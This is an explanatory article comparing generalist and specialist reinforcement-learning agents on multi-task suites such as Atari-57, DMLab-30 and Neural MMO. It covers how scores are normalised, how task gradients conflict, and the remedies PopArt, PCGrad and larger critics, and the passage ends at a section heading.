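# Generalist and specialist reinforcement-learning agents in multi-task games, and how multi-task test suites are scored

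## Agents, tasks and scores: what is being compared

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives rewards that depend on what happens, and adjusts itself to collect more reward later. Video games have long been a standard testing ground because they score play automatically and a program can play them millions of times. Researchers build both specialists, which each learn one task, and generalists, which are single neural networks trained on many tasks with one set of weights (the adjustable numbers that determine the network's behaviour). Finding out which kind does better is much harder than running both on the same games and comparing their points.

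Some vocabulary first. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the current screen, and picks an action, such as a joystick move. One observation and one action by one agent make an agent step, the usual unit of training experience. An episode runs from the start of a game to its end, or to a time limit. The policy is the rule by which the agent acts: Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, define it as a map from each state of the environment to a probability for every action. The return is the total reward from some step *t* onward, often with later rewards discounted:

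G<sub>t</sub> = R<sub>t+1</sub> + γR<sub>t+2</sub> + γ²R<sub>t+3</sub> + …

Here R is the reward at each step and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. The goal of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

The deep Q-network, or DQN, is an example of learning by trial and error. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, published by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues in 2015, presented it as a player of Atari console games. Its network takes in the four most recent screens and predicts the return that will follow each available action. The agent starts by acting entirely at random. Over the first million frames the share of random actions falls to 10%, and the rest of the time the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. Meanwhile, the training procedure stores each step in a memory and draws old steps from it at random. For each step drawn,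 it compares the network's prediction with the reward actually received plus γ times the best prediction for the next screen, and it adjusts the weights to narrow the gap.

DQN picks a new action only on every fourth frame of a game that runs at 60 frames a second. Atari papers often count frames rather than agent steps, and the two counts can differ by a factor of four. The DQN paper gives the training time as 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play, but 50 million frames at 60 a second come to under ten days. The figures agree only if "frames" means the ones on which the agent chose an action.

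A task is also distinct from the game in which it is set. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 2,000 publications on reinforcement-learning environments, separates the environment from the task. The environment consists of the possible states, the available actions and the rules by which one state leads to the next. The task adds a reward, a starting point, a discount factor and an end. One maze can therefore hold several tasks, such as finding the exit, patrolling the corridors or avoiding the traps. A task suite is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score agents together.

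### Three meanings of "general"

Researchers have described very different results as general, and sometimes they mean that the learning algorithm is general. Mnih and colleagues ran DQN on 49 Atari games with the same network design and settings, and it passed 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29 of them. But they trained a different network for each game, which produced 49 specialist agents. DreamerV3, a later agent that learns a predictive model of its environment and improves its policy inside that model, is general in the same sense. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* that it uses one training configuration on more than 150 tasks but learns a separate model and policy for each.

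A stronger claim is that one set of weights plays many games. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) trained a single network on 57 Atari games at once. Gato (2022) covered Atari, robot control and language with one network, and the more recent SIMA 2 and NitroGen do the same across collections of commercial games. *Massively Multiagent Minigames for Training Generalist Agents* (Choe, Sullivan and Suárez, 2024) uses "generalist" in this sense, for a policy that learns several small games at once, and "specialist" for a policy that learns one.

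Some agents can also handle games absent from their training. A network shared across games does not necessarily have this ability, so it has to be tested separately. "Multi-Game Decision Transformers", for instance, trained a network on 41 Atari games and then measured how well it adapted, with some further training, to five others. ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 benchmark, is a harder test because it puts a model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 into an unfamiliar game without written instructions, and the model has to discover both the rules and the goal.

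Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next. DQN trained a separate network for each of 49 games, which does not show whether one network could learn all 49. A network that has learned 57 games may still be useless on a game it was not trained on.

### How a generalist identifies its task

A specialist always has the same task, but a generalist needs some way to tell which of its tasks it currently faces, and the simplest is a label. Choe and colleagues give each agent 27 extra numbers along with its observation. Eleven are on-off flags for things such as whether the game is a team game and which parts of the rules are active. The other 16 represent the task. For the small games, they come from a hash of the reward function's source code, so they are effectively an arbitrary serial number. For a larger collection of tasks, the team had a language model read the reward code,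 then compressed its output from 2,048 numbers to 16. This difference matters for new tasks because a hash gives similar tasks unrelated labels, which the network can only memorize one by one. The language model may instead give similar tasks similar numbers.

Other agents, such as the SIMA agents, take instructions in ordinary language. An instruction to gather some resource makes sense in many games, but Luo and colleagues caution that the agent still has to recognise the resource and use the right controls in each new game.

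Espeholt and colleagues gave their network only the observations, with no indication of the task in training or in testing. Hessel and colleagues used the task's index number during training to keep a separate estimate of expected return for each task, but they withheld it from the policy, which at test time must infer the task from the screen and perhaps from early rewards. This is not much of a handicap on Atari, where most of the games look nothing like one another. Inferring the task this way would fail in a world that holds many tasks at once, where the screen shows the same ground whether the agent is supposed to fish or to fight.

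### Three test beds

**Atari-57** is a set of 57 games for the Atari 2600 console, including sports, shooters, mazes and action games. Researchers run them through a program called the Arcade Learning Environment, released in 2013. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) stress in *Atari-5* that the games were designed for people, so even those that defeat every machine are known to have solutions a human can learn. Each game has its own world, controls and single task, which makes the suite a severe test for a shared network. Conventions that seem minor, such as the time limit, affect the results. Most published agents play under a limit of 108,000 frames per game, or half an hour. Aitchison and colleagues note that in the shooter Demon Attack, a short limit rewards taking risks to score quickly, while a much longer one rewards staying alive.

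**DMLab-30** is a suite of 30 levels built in DeepMind Lab, a first-person, three-dimensional environment. Espeholt and colleagues introduced it for multi-task training. Some levels are mazes to explore, some require the agent to follow a written instruction, some are games of laser tag against scripted opponents, and some reproduce memory and perception tests from psychology. *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the suite's purpose as challenging a broad range of "cognitive capabilities". The levels have much more in common than Atari games do because they share the same camera and physics. Two of them have held-out versions for testing. Hessel and colleagues found that the action set used by the agent in the first published results made some tasks impossible to solve, so they had to enlarge it to make a fair comparison.

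**Neural MMO** takes its design from massively multiplayer online games. *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2021) describes a map of square tiles of grass, forest, stone, water and lava. Agents use up food and water at every time step and lose health when either runs out, so they have to forage, usually among other agents. They can attack one another at close quarters, at range or by magic, and their skills rise with use. The second version, described in *Neural MMO 2.0* (Suárez, Isola and colleagues, 2023), has professions such as fishing and alchemy, scripted characters, 16 types of item and a market where agents trade. In the standard setting, 128 agents share a map of 128 by 128 tiles, and each agent observes only the 225 tiles around it. A program generates the maps, so memorising one is of little use. The second version also lets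 researchers define a task, such as reaching level 10 in fishing, with a short piece of code that scores an agent's progress from 0 to 1. Choe and colleagues later built a set of minigames in the same world.

In Neural MMO, the specialist or generalist under test is the network, not any one character, because most or all of the 128 characters on the map run the same weights during training. A single tick of the game clock can therefore yield 128 agent steps. Survival also depends on who else is on the map, whereas an Atari game is the same for every agent that plays it. For this reason, Choe and colleagues score the competitive games with an Elo rating, which is inferred from wins and losses and predicts how often one agent beats another.

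### From points to normalised scores

Where a game does produce points, they have no fixed relation to the points of another game. Players score in Pong by winning rallies and in Breakout by knocking out bricks. *Agent57* (2020) reports that the agent of that name averaged about 999,998 on Seaquest, 992,341 on Video Pinball, 127 on Robotank, 24 on Tennis and −4,203 on Skiing. The mean of those five scores is roughly 397,657, and nearly all of it comes from Seaquest and Video Pinball. Going from losing every point of Pong to winning every point would add only 42 to an agent's score, less than 0.005% of the Seaquest score. The problem is milder in DMLab-30. DreamerV3's scores in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) include 33.8 on a recognition test and 665.5 on a level where the agent must select an object from a description, but this does not mean that it was twenty times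 better at the second.

The usual remedy is to rescale each task's score before averaging. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, spell out the formula in their plain-language account of DQN, there with a professional games tester as the reference:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (reference − random)

Normalised scores set random play at 0 and the reference at 1, or 100%. For Pong, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, use −20.7 as the random score and 14.6 as the human score. They trained an agent called DIAMOND that averaged 19.7, which gives a normalised score of (19.7 + 20.7) / (14.6 + 20.7) = 40.4 / 35.3, or 1.14, slightly better than the human. Their copy of DreamerV3 averaged −5.5, a losing score in Pong, which normalises to 0.43, a little under halfway from random play to human play.

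The formula sets the random score to 0 and the human score to 1 in every game, but it does not give games the same maximum. A perfect Pong score of 21 normalises to 1.18, and no agent can exceed it. In Breakout the random score is 1.7 and the human score is 30.5, so an agent that reached 300 would have a normalised score of 10.4. Breakout would still dominate a plain average of the two games.

Whether specialists or generalists come out ahead depends on choices made before any agent plays. One is what counts as the same amount of training. Espeholt and colleagues gave each Atari specialist 200 million frames and their generalist 11.4 billion, which is the same amount per game but 57 times as much per network. Evaluators must also choose whose play defines scores of 0 and 1, and whether every task carries the same weight. Equal weights would make items count far more than survival in Neural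 MMO, whose evaluation set has one survival task and dozens about items. The number of training runs matters too, because runs that differ only in the training seed, the random starting point, can end with quite different scores. Lu and colleagues trained each of their five agents only once, so luck could account for some of the differences between them. Finally, a generalist's lead on the tasks it practised may not carry over fully to new tasks or games.

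## The case for one agent per task

A specialist has its own network, so all the weights can serve one task, every update aims to improve the score on that task, and the designers can choose settings and controls to suit it. A generalist's tasks have to share a network, and Hessel and colleagues describe them as competing for the limited resources of a single learning system. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) note that learning all the tasks at once sometimes gives worse results and uses more data than learning each one alone. If the designers know in advance which game an agent will play, they could train one network per game and load the right one.

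How good this case is depends on how much tasks really interfere with one another, and on whether the interference has a cheap cure.

### How one task's training can harm another

A network learns through many small changes to its weights. For any one task, the gradient is the list of changes, one number per weight, that would improve performance fastest. A generalist with two tasks usually moves its weights along the sum of the two gradients, g<sub>1</sub> + g<sub>2</sub>. For a small step, the effect on task 1 is proportional to

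|g<sub>1</sub>|² + g<sub>1</sub>·g<sub>2</sub>

The first term is task 1's gain from its own gradient. The second is its gain or loss from task 2's gradient, and equals the length of g<sub>1</sub> times the length of g<sub>2</sub> times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite. Yu and colleagues call two gradients conflicting when the cosine is negative.

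A cosine of −0.2 between the two tasks' gradients, g<sub>1</sub> and g<sub>2</sub>, is a mild conflict. If both gradients have length 1, the dot product of g<sub>1</sub> with the joint step g<sub>1</sub> + g<sub>2</sub> is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so task 1 improves a little more slowly than it would alone. If g<sub>2</sub> has length 10 instead, the dot product is 1 − 2 = −1, and the joint step makes the agent worse at task 1. Task 2 still improves almost as fast as it would alone, since its own dot product is 100 − 2 = 98. When one gradient is ten times as long as the other, any cosine below −0.1 makes the agent worse at the task with the shorter gradient.

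Yu and colleagues argue that tasks with conflicting gradients seriously harm each other only when the gradients also differ greatly in length and the curvature is high, meaning that the gradient changes quickly as the weights move. They call these three conditions the "tragic triad". When all three hold, a step helps the task with the larger gradient less than its gradient predicts, and hurts the other task more.

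Updates from different games usually differ in size. The IMPALA agent, for instance, has one output for its policy and another that estimates the expected return. Training makes an action more likely if the return was above the estimate and less likely if it was below, by an amount proportional to the difference. A game with returns a hundred times larger therefore tends to produce updates a hundred times larger. Hessel and colleagues attribute the size of the updates to the size of the rewards, how often they arrive, and how well the agent already plays. The problem is hard to fix in advance because a game takes up a growing share of the learning as the agent improves at it.

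### The record on Atari-57

Espeholt and colleagues trained one IMPALA network on all 57 Atari games. They also trained a separate specialist for each game, using the same algorithm and deep network design. The specialists' mean human-normalised score was 957.6%, against 176.9% for the generalist. The generalist's median score was 59.7%.

Those means exaggerate the gap because a few games with very high scores dominate them. In Breakout, using the reference scores given earlier, the specialist's normalised score is about 2,730% and the generalist's is about 118%, so both beat the human. Medians are less sensitive to such games, but the specialists of the time were well ahead on medians too. Reactor, another algorithm that trains one agent per game, had a median of 187% in the same comparison.

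The raw scores of the IMPALA agents on seven games show how uneven the difference was:

| Game | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Alien | 15,962 | 2,345 |
| Asterix | 300,732 | 2,609 |
| Breakout | 787 | 36 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97 |
| Enduro | 0 | 971 |
| Freeway | 0 | 21 |
| Frostbite | 318 | 2,744 |

The specialists won overall even though all 57 used the same fixed settings, while the generalist had population-based training. In that method, 24 copies learn side by side and their settings adapt as they train. This tuning may explain part of the generalist's lead on Enduro, Freeway and Frostbite, and practice on the other games may explain some of the rest. Specialists can learn these three games, since Reactor scored 2,230 on Enduro, 31 on Freeway and 8,042 on Frostbite.

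The generalist also depended on reward clipping, which Atari researchers adopted from DQN. Clipping limits every reward to the range from −1 to 1, so that games with large rewards don't dominate training. It also means that the agent's objective differs slightly from the game's score. If a common target is worth 10 points and a rare one 1,000, both give a clipped reward of 1, and the agent has no reason to prefer the rare one. Hessel and colleagues point out that when no reward is negative, the agent maximises how often it scores and ignores how much. Clipping also doesn't change how often rewards arrive, so a game that gives a reward every second still produces far larger returns than one that gives a reward every minute.

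When Hessel and colleagues trained IMPALA on the games' true rewards instead of clipped ones, its median human-normalized score fell from 59.7% to 0.3%, which means it learned almost nothing on at least half of the games. This is the strongest single piece of evidence for training one agent per task, but it also shows that much of the trouble came from differences in reward scale between games.

### PopArt: putting returns on one scale

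Hessel and colleagues' remedy was a multi-task version of PopArt, short for "preserving outputs precisely, while adaptively rescaling targets". Two of the team, Matteo Hessel and Hado van Hasselt, had helped introduce the original in 2016 for single-task agents.

1. For each game, the training procedure keeps a running mean of the returns, μ, and a running mean of their squares, ν. After each stretch of play with return G, it sets μ to (1 − β)μ + βG and ν to (1 − β)ν + βG². The standard deviation is then σ = √(ν − μ²). With β at 0.0003, these figures reflect roughly the last few thousand stretches of play in that game.
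2. The network has a separate output for each game, which predicts a normalised return n. The prediction in real points is σn + μ.
3. Updates to both the prediction and the policy use the normalised error, (G − μ)/σ − n, where IMPALA would use the raw difference in points. A typical surprise in one game now has about the same effect on the weights as a typical surprise in another.
4. Whenever μ and σ change to new values μ′ and σ′, the procedure also changes the last layer of the network, which computes n from weights w and an offset b. The new weights are w′ = (σ/σ′)w and the new offset is b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′.

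Without the last-layer correction, a change of scale would corrupt the network's learned predictions of returns. Suppose μ is 100, σ is 10 and the network outputs 1.5 for some screen, which means a prediction of 115 points. The agent then improves, and the statistics move to μ′ = 200 and σ′ = 50. An output of 1.5 for the same screen would now mean 275 points. The correction changes the output to (15 + 100 − 200)/50 = −1.7, which keeps the prediction at 50 × (−1.7) + 200 = 115 points.

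The scales differed widely between games. Without clipping, μ rose above 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never passed 15 in Bowling. In Q\*bert the statistics grew by orders of magnitude during training, so no fixed rescaling could have tracked them.

With PopArt, the generalist's median score on Atari-57 was 110.7% with clipped rewards and 107.0% without clipping. In a harder test, where each game began from a position taken from human play, the medians were 101.5% and 93.7%, respectively. The separate outputs add some capacity, so Hessel and colleagues also trained an agent that had them but did not normalise. It did slightly worse than plain IMPALA, so the gain came from the normalisation.

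This is strong evidence against the specialist argument. A network of nearly the same size, on the same games, went from learning almost nothing on half of them to beating the human reference on more than half, so limited capacity cannot have been the main obstacle. PopArt also beat a collection of 57 DQN agents that had used the same total number of frames. It did not overtake the best specialists of its day, however, and its median was still far below Reactor's 187%.

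The same experiments also show that a poor choice of controls can lower a multi-task score, and a reader might easily mistake the loss for interference between tasks. The IMPALA generalist, which had already slightly outscored its own specialists on DMLab-30, had a published score of 49.4% there. The enlarged action set mentioned earlier (fifteen actions instead of nine, with finer and coarser turns and a way to look up and down) raised that baseline by nine points to 58.4% before Hessel and colleagues added any multi-task technique. PopArt then raised it to 72.8%.

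### Removing the conflict from the gradients

PopArt evens out the lengths of the gradients and leaves their directions alone. Yu and colleagues attacked the directions, with a method called PCGrad (for "projecting conflicting gradients"). It computes a gradient for each task and compares them in pairs. If the cosine is zero or positive, it changes nothing. If the cosine is negative, it removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

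g<sub>1</sub> becomes g<sub>1</sub> − (g<sub>1</sub>·g<sub>2</sub> / |g<sub>2</sub>|²) g<sub>2</sub>

and likewise for g<sub>2</sub>. With more than two tasks, it goes through the others in random order.

In the example with lengths 1 and 10 and a cosine of −0.2, g<sub>1</sub> becomes g<sub>1</sub> + 0.02g<sub>2</sub>, and g<sub>2</sub> becomes g<sub>2</sub> + 2g<sub>1</sub>. The joint step is then 3g<sub>1</sub> + 1.02g<sub>2</sub>. Its effect on task 1 is 0.96, compared with −1 for the plain sum, and its effect on task 2 drops only from 98 to 96.

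Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad on Meta-World, a suite in which a simulated robot arm opens doors, presses buttons and moves objects. One network trained with PCGrad learned all ten tasks in the smaller version and about 70% of the fifty in the larger. Ordinary joint training learned fewer than half the tasks in either version. Separate specialists eventually matched PCGrad's success rates, but they needed about 2 million more samples on the ten tasks and 15 million more on the fifty.

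The method has less theoretical support than the example suggests. Yu and colleagues proved that it converges only for two tasks with convex (bowl-shaped) losses, and even then it may stop where the gradients are exactly opposed. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes a rival method, objects that PCGrad has no clear objective that each step improves, and that the random order matters a good deal in practice, which is odd if the benefit comes from removing conflict.

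*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) presented a more damaging criticism. "Unitary scalarization" means adding up the tasks' losses and training on the sum. The paper compared this with PCGrad and several other special methods, giving every method the same standard aids from single-task learning: a larger memory of past steps, a penalty on large weights in the policy, and better normalisation of rewards. On Meta-World, no special method did significantly better than the sum. PCGrad's average on the fifty tasks was slightly higher, but a run took more than a week, compared with about 15 hours for summing, because PCGrad needs a separate gradient for every task.

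Kurin and colleagues attribute the plain sum's poor results in earlier experiments to a lack of reward normalisation, which is much the same fault that PopArt corrects. They also prove that PCGrad always amounts to reweighting the tasks' gradients, as the factors 3 and 1.02 in the example illustrate. With more than two tasks, the weights are partly random. They suspect that PCGrad helps by evening out the scales of returns and by adding noise, a known way to reduce overfitting. They do not rule out that the plain sum would fail on some problems. Still, anyone claiming that tasks are incompatible should first normalise the rewards and tune the plain-sum baseline.

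### What recent work has found about the causes

The argument from capacity has also weakened. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) compared a plain network with three hidden layers to designs built to keep tasks apart on Meta-World. When they widened the plain network until it had as many weights as each special design, it matched or beat them. Most of the benefit came from enlarging the critic, the part that estimates returns. With a full-sized critic, they could shrink the policy network to a fifth of its width and lose little, while shrinking the critic did serious damage. This makes sense because the critic has to predict returns for every task.

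Their other finding is more direct evidence against specialists. Large networks trained on few tasks showed signs of losing plasticity, the ability to continue learning, while equally large networks trained on more tasks kept it. Extra capacity may therefore be easier to use in a generalist.

Atari remains harder, and loss of plasticity can limit a generalist there. In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a planning agent called UniZero on eight Atari games at once. It quickly mastered Pong, but on Seaquest and Chopper Command its performance improved for a while and then collapsed. At the same point, a growing share of the network's units stopped responding to any input, and the values in its internal state grew much larger. Pu and colleagues attribute this to gradients from easy games overwhelming those from harder ones, and to a shared network that fails to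 keep enough distinct features. The timing fits that explanation but does not prove it, since the dead units could be a symptom of the collapse.

Their attempts at a cure are informative. Telling the network which game it was playing sped up early learning and did little afterwards. Correcting the gradients gave inconsistent results and made each training step about 40% slower. The most effective change was a mixture of experts, a design in which a learned switch sends each input through a few of many small subnetworks. On a 26-game suite with little training data, separate UniZero specialists had a mean normalised score of 0.38 and a median of 0.21. Plain joint training gave 0.31 and 0.16, and the new agent, ScaleZero, 0.39 and 0.16. So the mean recovered fully and the median not at all. The cure is also something of a concession to the specialists, since it works by letting different games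 use different weights. (Generalist-specialist learning makes a similar compromise in the training process.)

Outside games, *MorphAct* (2026) measured how often tasks conflict in robot-control models. It compared gradients from batches of data on 65 tasks. In the part of the model that handles vision and language, 47.8% of comparisons between different tasks had a negative cosine. But so did 38.9% of comparisons between batches from the same task, so most of this apparent conflict is ordinary variation between batches. An actual update on one task raised the loss on a median of 32 of the other 64 tasks, about as many as it helped.

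An average over the whole network can also hide conflict between tasks. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) examines a model that learned mathematics and question answering together by reinforcement learning. The cosine between the two tasks' full gradients stayed close to zero throughout training, yet the gradients conflicted consistently in some modules and reinforced each other in others. This evidence is only suggestive, and the study treats it that way, but it would help explain why methods that act on the whole gradient have such mixed results.

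The most optimistic finding for generalists is from research on language models. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics, science, logic and programming, one after another. Supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, cut average performance by 23.1% relative to the starting model, while reinforcement learning on the same sequence raised it by 24.9%. Reinforcement learning changed the weights by more than a hundred times less than fine-tuning did, and its changes for different subjects were almost exactly at right angles. In the formula above, that makes g<sub>1</sub>·g<sub>2</sub> practically zero, so training on one task cannot worsen performance on another, however large its gradient is.

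Zhu and colleagues partly credit the way their algorithm scores answers. It makes several attempts at each question, then subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, much as PopArt does. The result probably does not carry over to Atari agents, because Zhu and colleagues' model could already do all four tasks to some degree and needed only small adjustments, while an agent that starts from random play has to learn nearly everything.

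### The best specialists on Atari

Agents that learn one game at a time still get the highest Atari scores. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists LBC, which has a mean human-normalised score above 10,000%, among the leaders. The human baseline for that score is a person with two hours of practice. No agent had reached an average of 80% when scores were measured against human world records instead.

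*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, an agent that learns each game separately. It has the best results on a set of ten difficult games among agents that learn from a single stream of play rather than from many copies of the game running in parallel. Its largest gains are in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are rare and pressing buttons at random hardly ever earns one.

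Wayfarer invents its own skills. One network learns features of the game that change slowly as the agent plays, such as which region it has reached. A second learns skills that push each feature up or down, without using any reward from the game. A third learns from the score to choose between single actions and whole skills. Wayfarer also compresses its estimates of return instead of clipping rewards. For an estimate z, the function is close to sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1), which turns 100 into about 9 and 10,000 into about 99. Large rewards therefore still count for more than small ones, but they no longer overwhelm the learning.

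Wayfarer uses the same settings for all ten games, as DQN did for its 49. So although the freedom to tune an agent to its task is in principle half of the case for specialists, it has played little part in some of the best-known specialist results. The advantage of these agents comes from devoting a whole network and all of its training to one game.

Specialists also outperform general-purpose models that have had no such training. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gave vision-language models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, written instructions for 20 Atari games and paused the game while each model chose an action. Publicly available specialists could also be run on 16 of the games, and they came first on 14. None of the three models named here is its maker's newest, and each run lasted only 30 seconds. The comparison shows how much practice at a particular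 game helps, but not how a specialist would fare against a generalist that had practised all 16.

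## The case for one agent for all tasks

If thirty tasks share the same camera and physics, thirty specialist networks must each learn to recognise walls, judge distances and steer, while a generalist can learn these skills once. A generalist can also learn a skill where practice is easy and use it where practice is hard. Suppose an agent is rewarded for hitting an opponent, but an untrained agent almost never hits one in a large arena. A specialist trained only in that arena gets almost no reward to learn from, whereas a generalist can first learn to aim in a small, crowded one. Varied experience may also make large networks worthwhile, because a single task may not make use of all the extra weights.

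All three arguments predict positive transfer, in which training on one task makes the agent better at another.

### Gains and losses on DMLab-30

IMPALA provided early large-scale evidence for using one agent across tasks in 2018. Espeholt and colleagues trained one network on all 30 levels of DMLab-30, and a separate specialist with the same deep architecture on each level. They normalised every score against human play and capped it at 100%. The generalist averaged 49.4% and the specialists 44.5%. The generalist scored higher on 19 levels, lower on eight and the same on three.

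Averaging the capped scores by type of level shows where the gains and losses fell:

| Type of level | Levels | Specialists | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring mazes for goals and objects | 8 | 56% | 72% |
| Written instructions and questions | 4 | 58% | 82% |
| Mazes with irreversible paths | 2 | 25% | 38% |
| Laser tag | 4 | 15% | 19% |
| Puzzles and objects in rooms | 5 | 41% | 39% |
| Tests from psychology | 4 | 20% | 19% |
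| Natural-looking terrain | 3 | 86% | 50% |

The laser tag levels fit the idea that easy tasks teach skills for hard ones. The specialists did no better than random play on three of the four levels. The exception was a small arena with three opponents, where accidental hits are presumably most likely, and there the specialist scored 19.1 to the generalist's 11.3. But the generalist beat random play on all four levels, and in the large arena with three opponents it scored 4.1 and the specialist −0.1. It may have learned to tag in the small, crowded arena and then used the skill in the others, but no experiment tested this. Similarly, on a level with randomly chosen written instructions, the specialist scored −49.9, worse than random play, and the generalist scored 66.8.

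The generalist trailed the specialists most on natural-looking terrain, where the specialists scored close to humans. The largest gap was on a level with a fixed map, where the generalist scored 12.2 and the specialist scored 34.7. An agent can score higher on a fixed map by memorising it, but this does not help on any other level.

The generalist's overall lead is also smaller when neither side uses population-based training. The agent that scored 49.4% used it, and the specialists did not. A generalist trained without it scored 46.5%, only two points ahead of the specialists. Espeholt and colleagues also put the specialists at a disadvantage by choosing their settings for all 30 levels together instead of level by level.

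### A bigger value network for many tasks

IMPALA's networks were small, with 1.6 million weights in the deep version. Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) argued for much larger ones in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*. Their method, BRC, mainly enlarges the critic, the value network that predicts the return following an action. In the standard version for robot control, the critic's layers are 4,096 units wide and the policy network's are 256. Simply widening an ordinary critic made it worse, so BRC's critic also normalises the signals inside the network and adds each block's input to its output, which keeps training stable as the network grows.

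The critic also predicts returns in an unusual way. It outputs 101 probabilities, one for each of 101 evenly spaced returns between −10 and 10. To fit every task into this range, the training procedure rescales the rewards:

r′ = 10r / (Ḡ + λ)

Here Ḡ is the largest absolute return so far on that task, and λ accounts for a bonus that the algorithm gives for varied actions. If λ is negligible and Ḡ is 500 on one task and 5 on another, a reward of 5 on the first and a reward of 0.05 on the second both become 0.1.

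The critic learns by minimizing cross-entropy, which measures how far its predicted probabilities are from the target probabilities. The gradient at each output is the difference between the two probabilities, so it can never exceed 1, whereas with the more usual squared error it grows in proportion to the error. This addresses the same imbalance between tasks that PopArt does.

BRC identifies each task by a task embedding, a list of 32 numbers that the network receives along with its observation. Training adjusts these numbers together with the network's weights to reduce the critic's errors, and tasks for similar robot bodies ended up with similar numbers. On nine humanoid tasks, embeddings worked better than a separate output for each task at every network size tested.

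Nauman and colleagues used 283 tasks, including the 50 Meta-World tasks for a robot arm, walking and handling tasks for a simulated humanoid, running tasks for a simulated dog, 85 objects for a robot hand to manipulate, and 26 Atari games. Their main finding was that single-task agents stopped improving at about 64 million weights as they were made larger, while the multi-task agent was still improving beyond 250 million.

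The largest network, with a billion weights, learned 80 tasks across 12 robot bodies. It matched an earlier generalist, TD-MPC2, with almost 100 times less data. This shows that the larger network learns faster, but it doesn't show how well specialists of the same size would have done.

Nauman and colleagues also trained agents with every combination of BRC's three components: the large critic, the cross-entropy loss and the embeddings. The large critic accounted for about 60% of the improvement. Gradient conflicts became less common as the network grew, so a larger network may partly replace methods such as PCGrad.

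One objection is that the generalist trains on more data. With nine tasks and a million steps on each, it trains on nine million steps, while each specialist trains on one million. Nauman and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that the generalist needs far fewer updates, which addresses the difference in computation but not the difference in data. On 20 hard humanoid tasks, the generalist made a twentieth as many updates as the 20 specialists combined, though each update used a batch four times as large. It matched the best specialists' final performance with a fortieth as many updates.

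A better answer comes from another experiment, in which they trained agents on three, six or nine humanoid tasks and compared them on the three tasks they had all practised. Agents trained on more tasks did better on those three, most clearly when the networks were large. All the agents had the same amount of practice on the shared tasks, and the number of updates did not rise with the number of tasks. The extra data came entirely from other tasks, so the improvement is positive transfer.

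An agent might still learn to walk better from nine million steps of walking than from one million steps on each of nine tasks, which matters to someone who needs an agent only for walking. But covering all nine tasks takes nine million steps with either one generalist or nine specialists, and the generalist makes better use of them.

BRC's results on Atari are weaker than its averages suggest. Over 26 games, the generalist's mean human-normalised score was 0.849 and the specialists' was 0.667, but the specialists scored higher on 15 games. (One of the 15, Ms. Pac-Man, is doubtful because the specialist's score is the same as the one for Kung-Fu Master, probably a copying error.) Most of the difference in means comes from Boxing. The human score there is only 12.1, so the gap between the generalist's 45.1 and the specialist's −0.1 accounts for about 0.14 of the 0.18 lead. Without Boxing,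 the lead would be about 0.04.

### How far size explains the gains

McLean and colleagues also found that size mattered, since their plain network matched more elaborate designs once it was equally large. They trained on Meta-World's sets of 10 and 50 tasks, with two million steps per task and ten training seeds. The elaborate designs included one that routes each task through different modules, one that builds each task's weights from a shared set, and one that combines several expert networks. Widening the plain network beyond the size of these designs improved its results further, but by less and less.

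McLean and colleagues found that more tasks help a large network keep its plasticity. They based this on a count of dormant units, which have practically stopped responding. With 10 tasks, the widest network had the most dormant units, though its success rate was still good. With 50 tasks, even the largest networks had almost none. McLean and colleagues suggest that a large network with few tasks can use some units for each task and leave the rest idle, whereas many tasks keep the whole network in use.

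A specialist might get the same benefit. Each Meta-World task has up to 50 variations in object and goal positions, and McLean and colleagues say these may be part of what keeps the units active. If so, varying a single task more widely could also help a specialist use a large network. The study cannot settle this because it compared generalists only with one another. Meta-World also favours generalists because its tasks are short and much more alike than Atari games, rewards are frequent, and the agent receives exact positions instead of camera images.

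Work from 2026 confirms that larger generalists often do better, but the gains stop at different sizes. *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* trained networks on recorded experience from many environments and counted the environments in which each network reached at least 80% of a reference score. It reports substantial gains from 32 million to 308 million weights, then an apparent plateau up to 736 million. Limited memory forced the largest network to train on smaller batches, which may have held it back.

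Task difficulty seems to matter too. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), performance on games for teams of agents also rose with size and then levelled off, at much smaller sizes on the easier games than in a simulated warehouse where robots fetch shelves. The learning method matters as well. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two generalists, MR.Q and Newt, on a mixture of movement, handling, navigation and arcade tasks. MR.Q gained steadily from more data and larger networks, while Newt gained less and was more sensitive to its size. In the main training comparison, however, the two ended up with similar scores.

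### Games that share little

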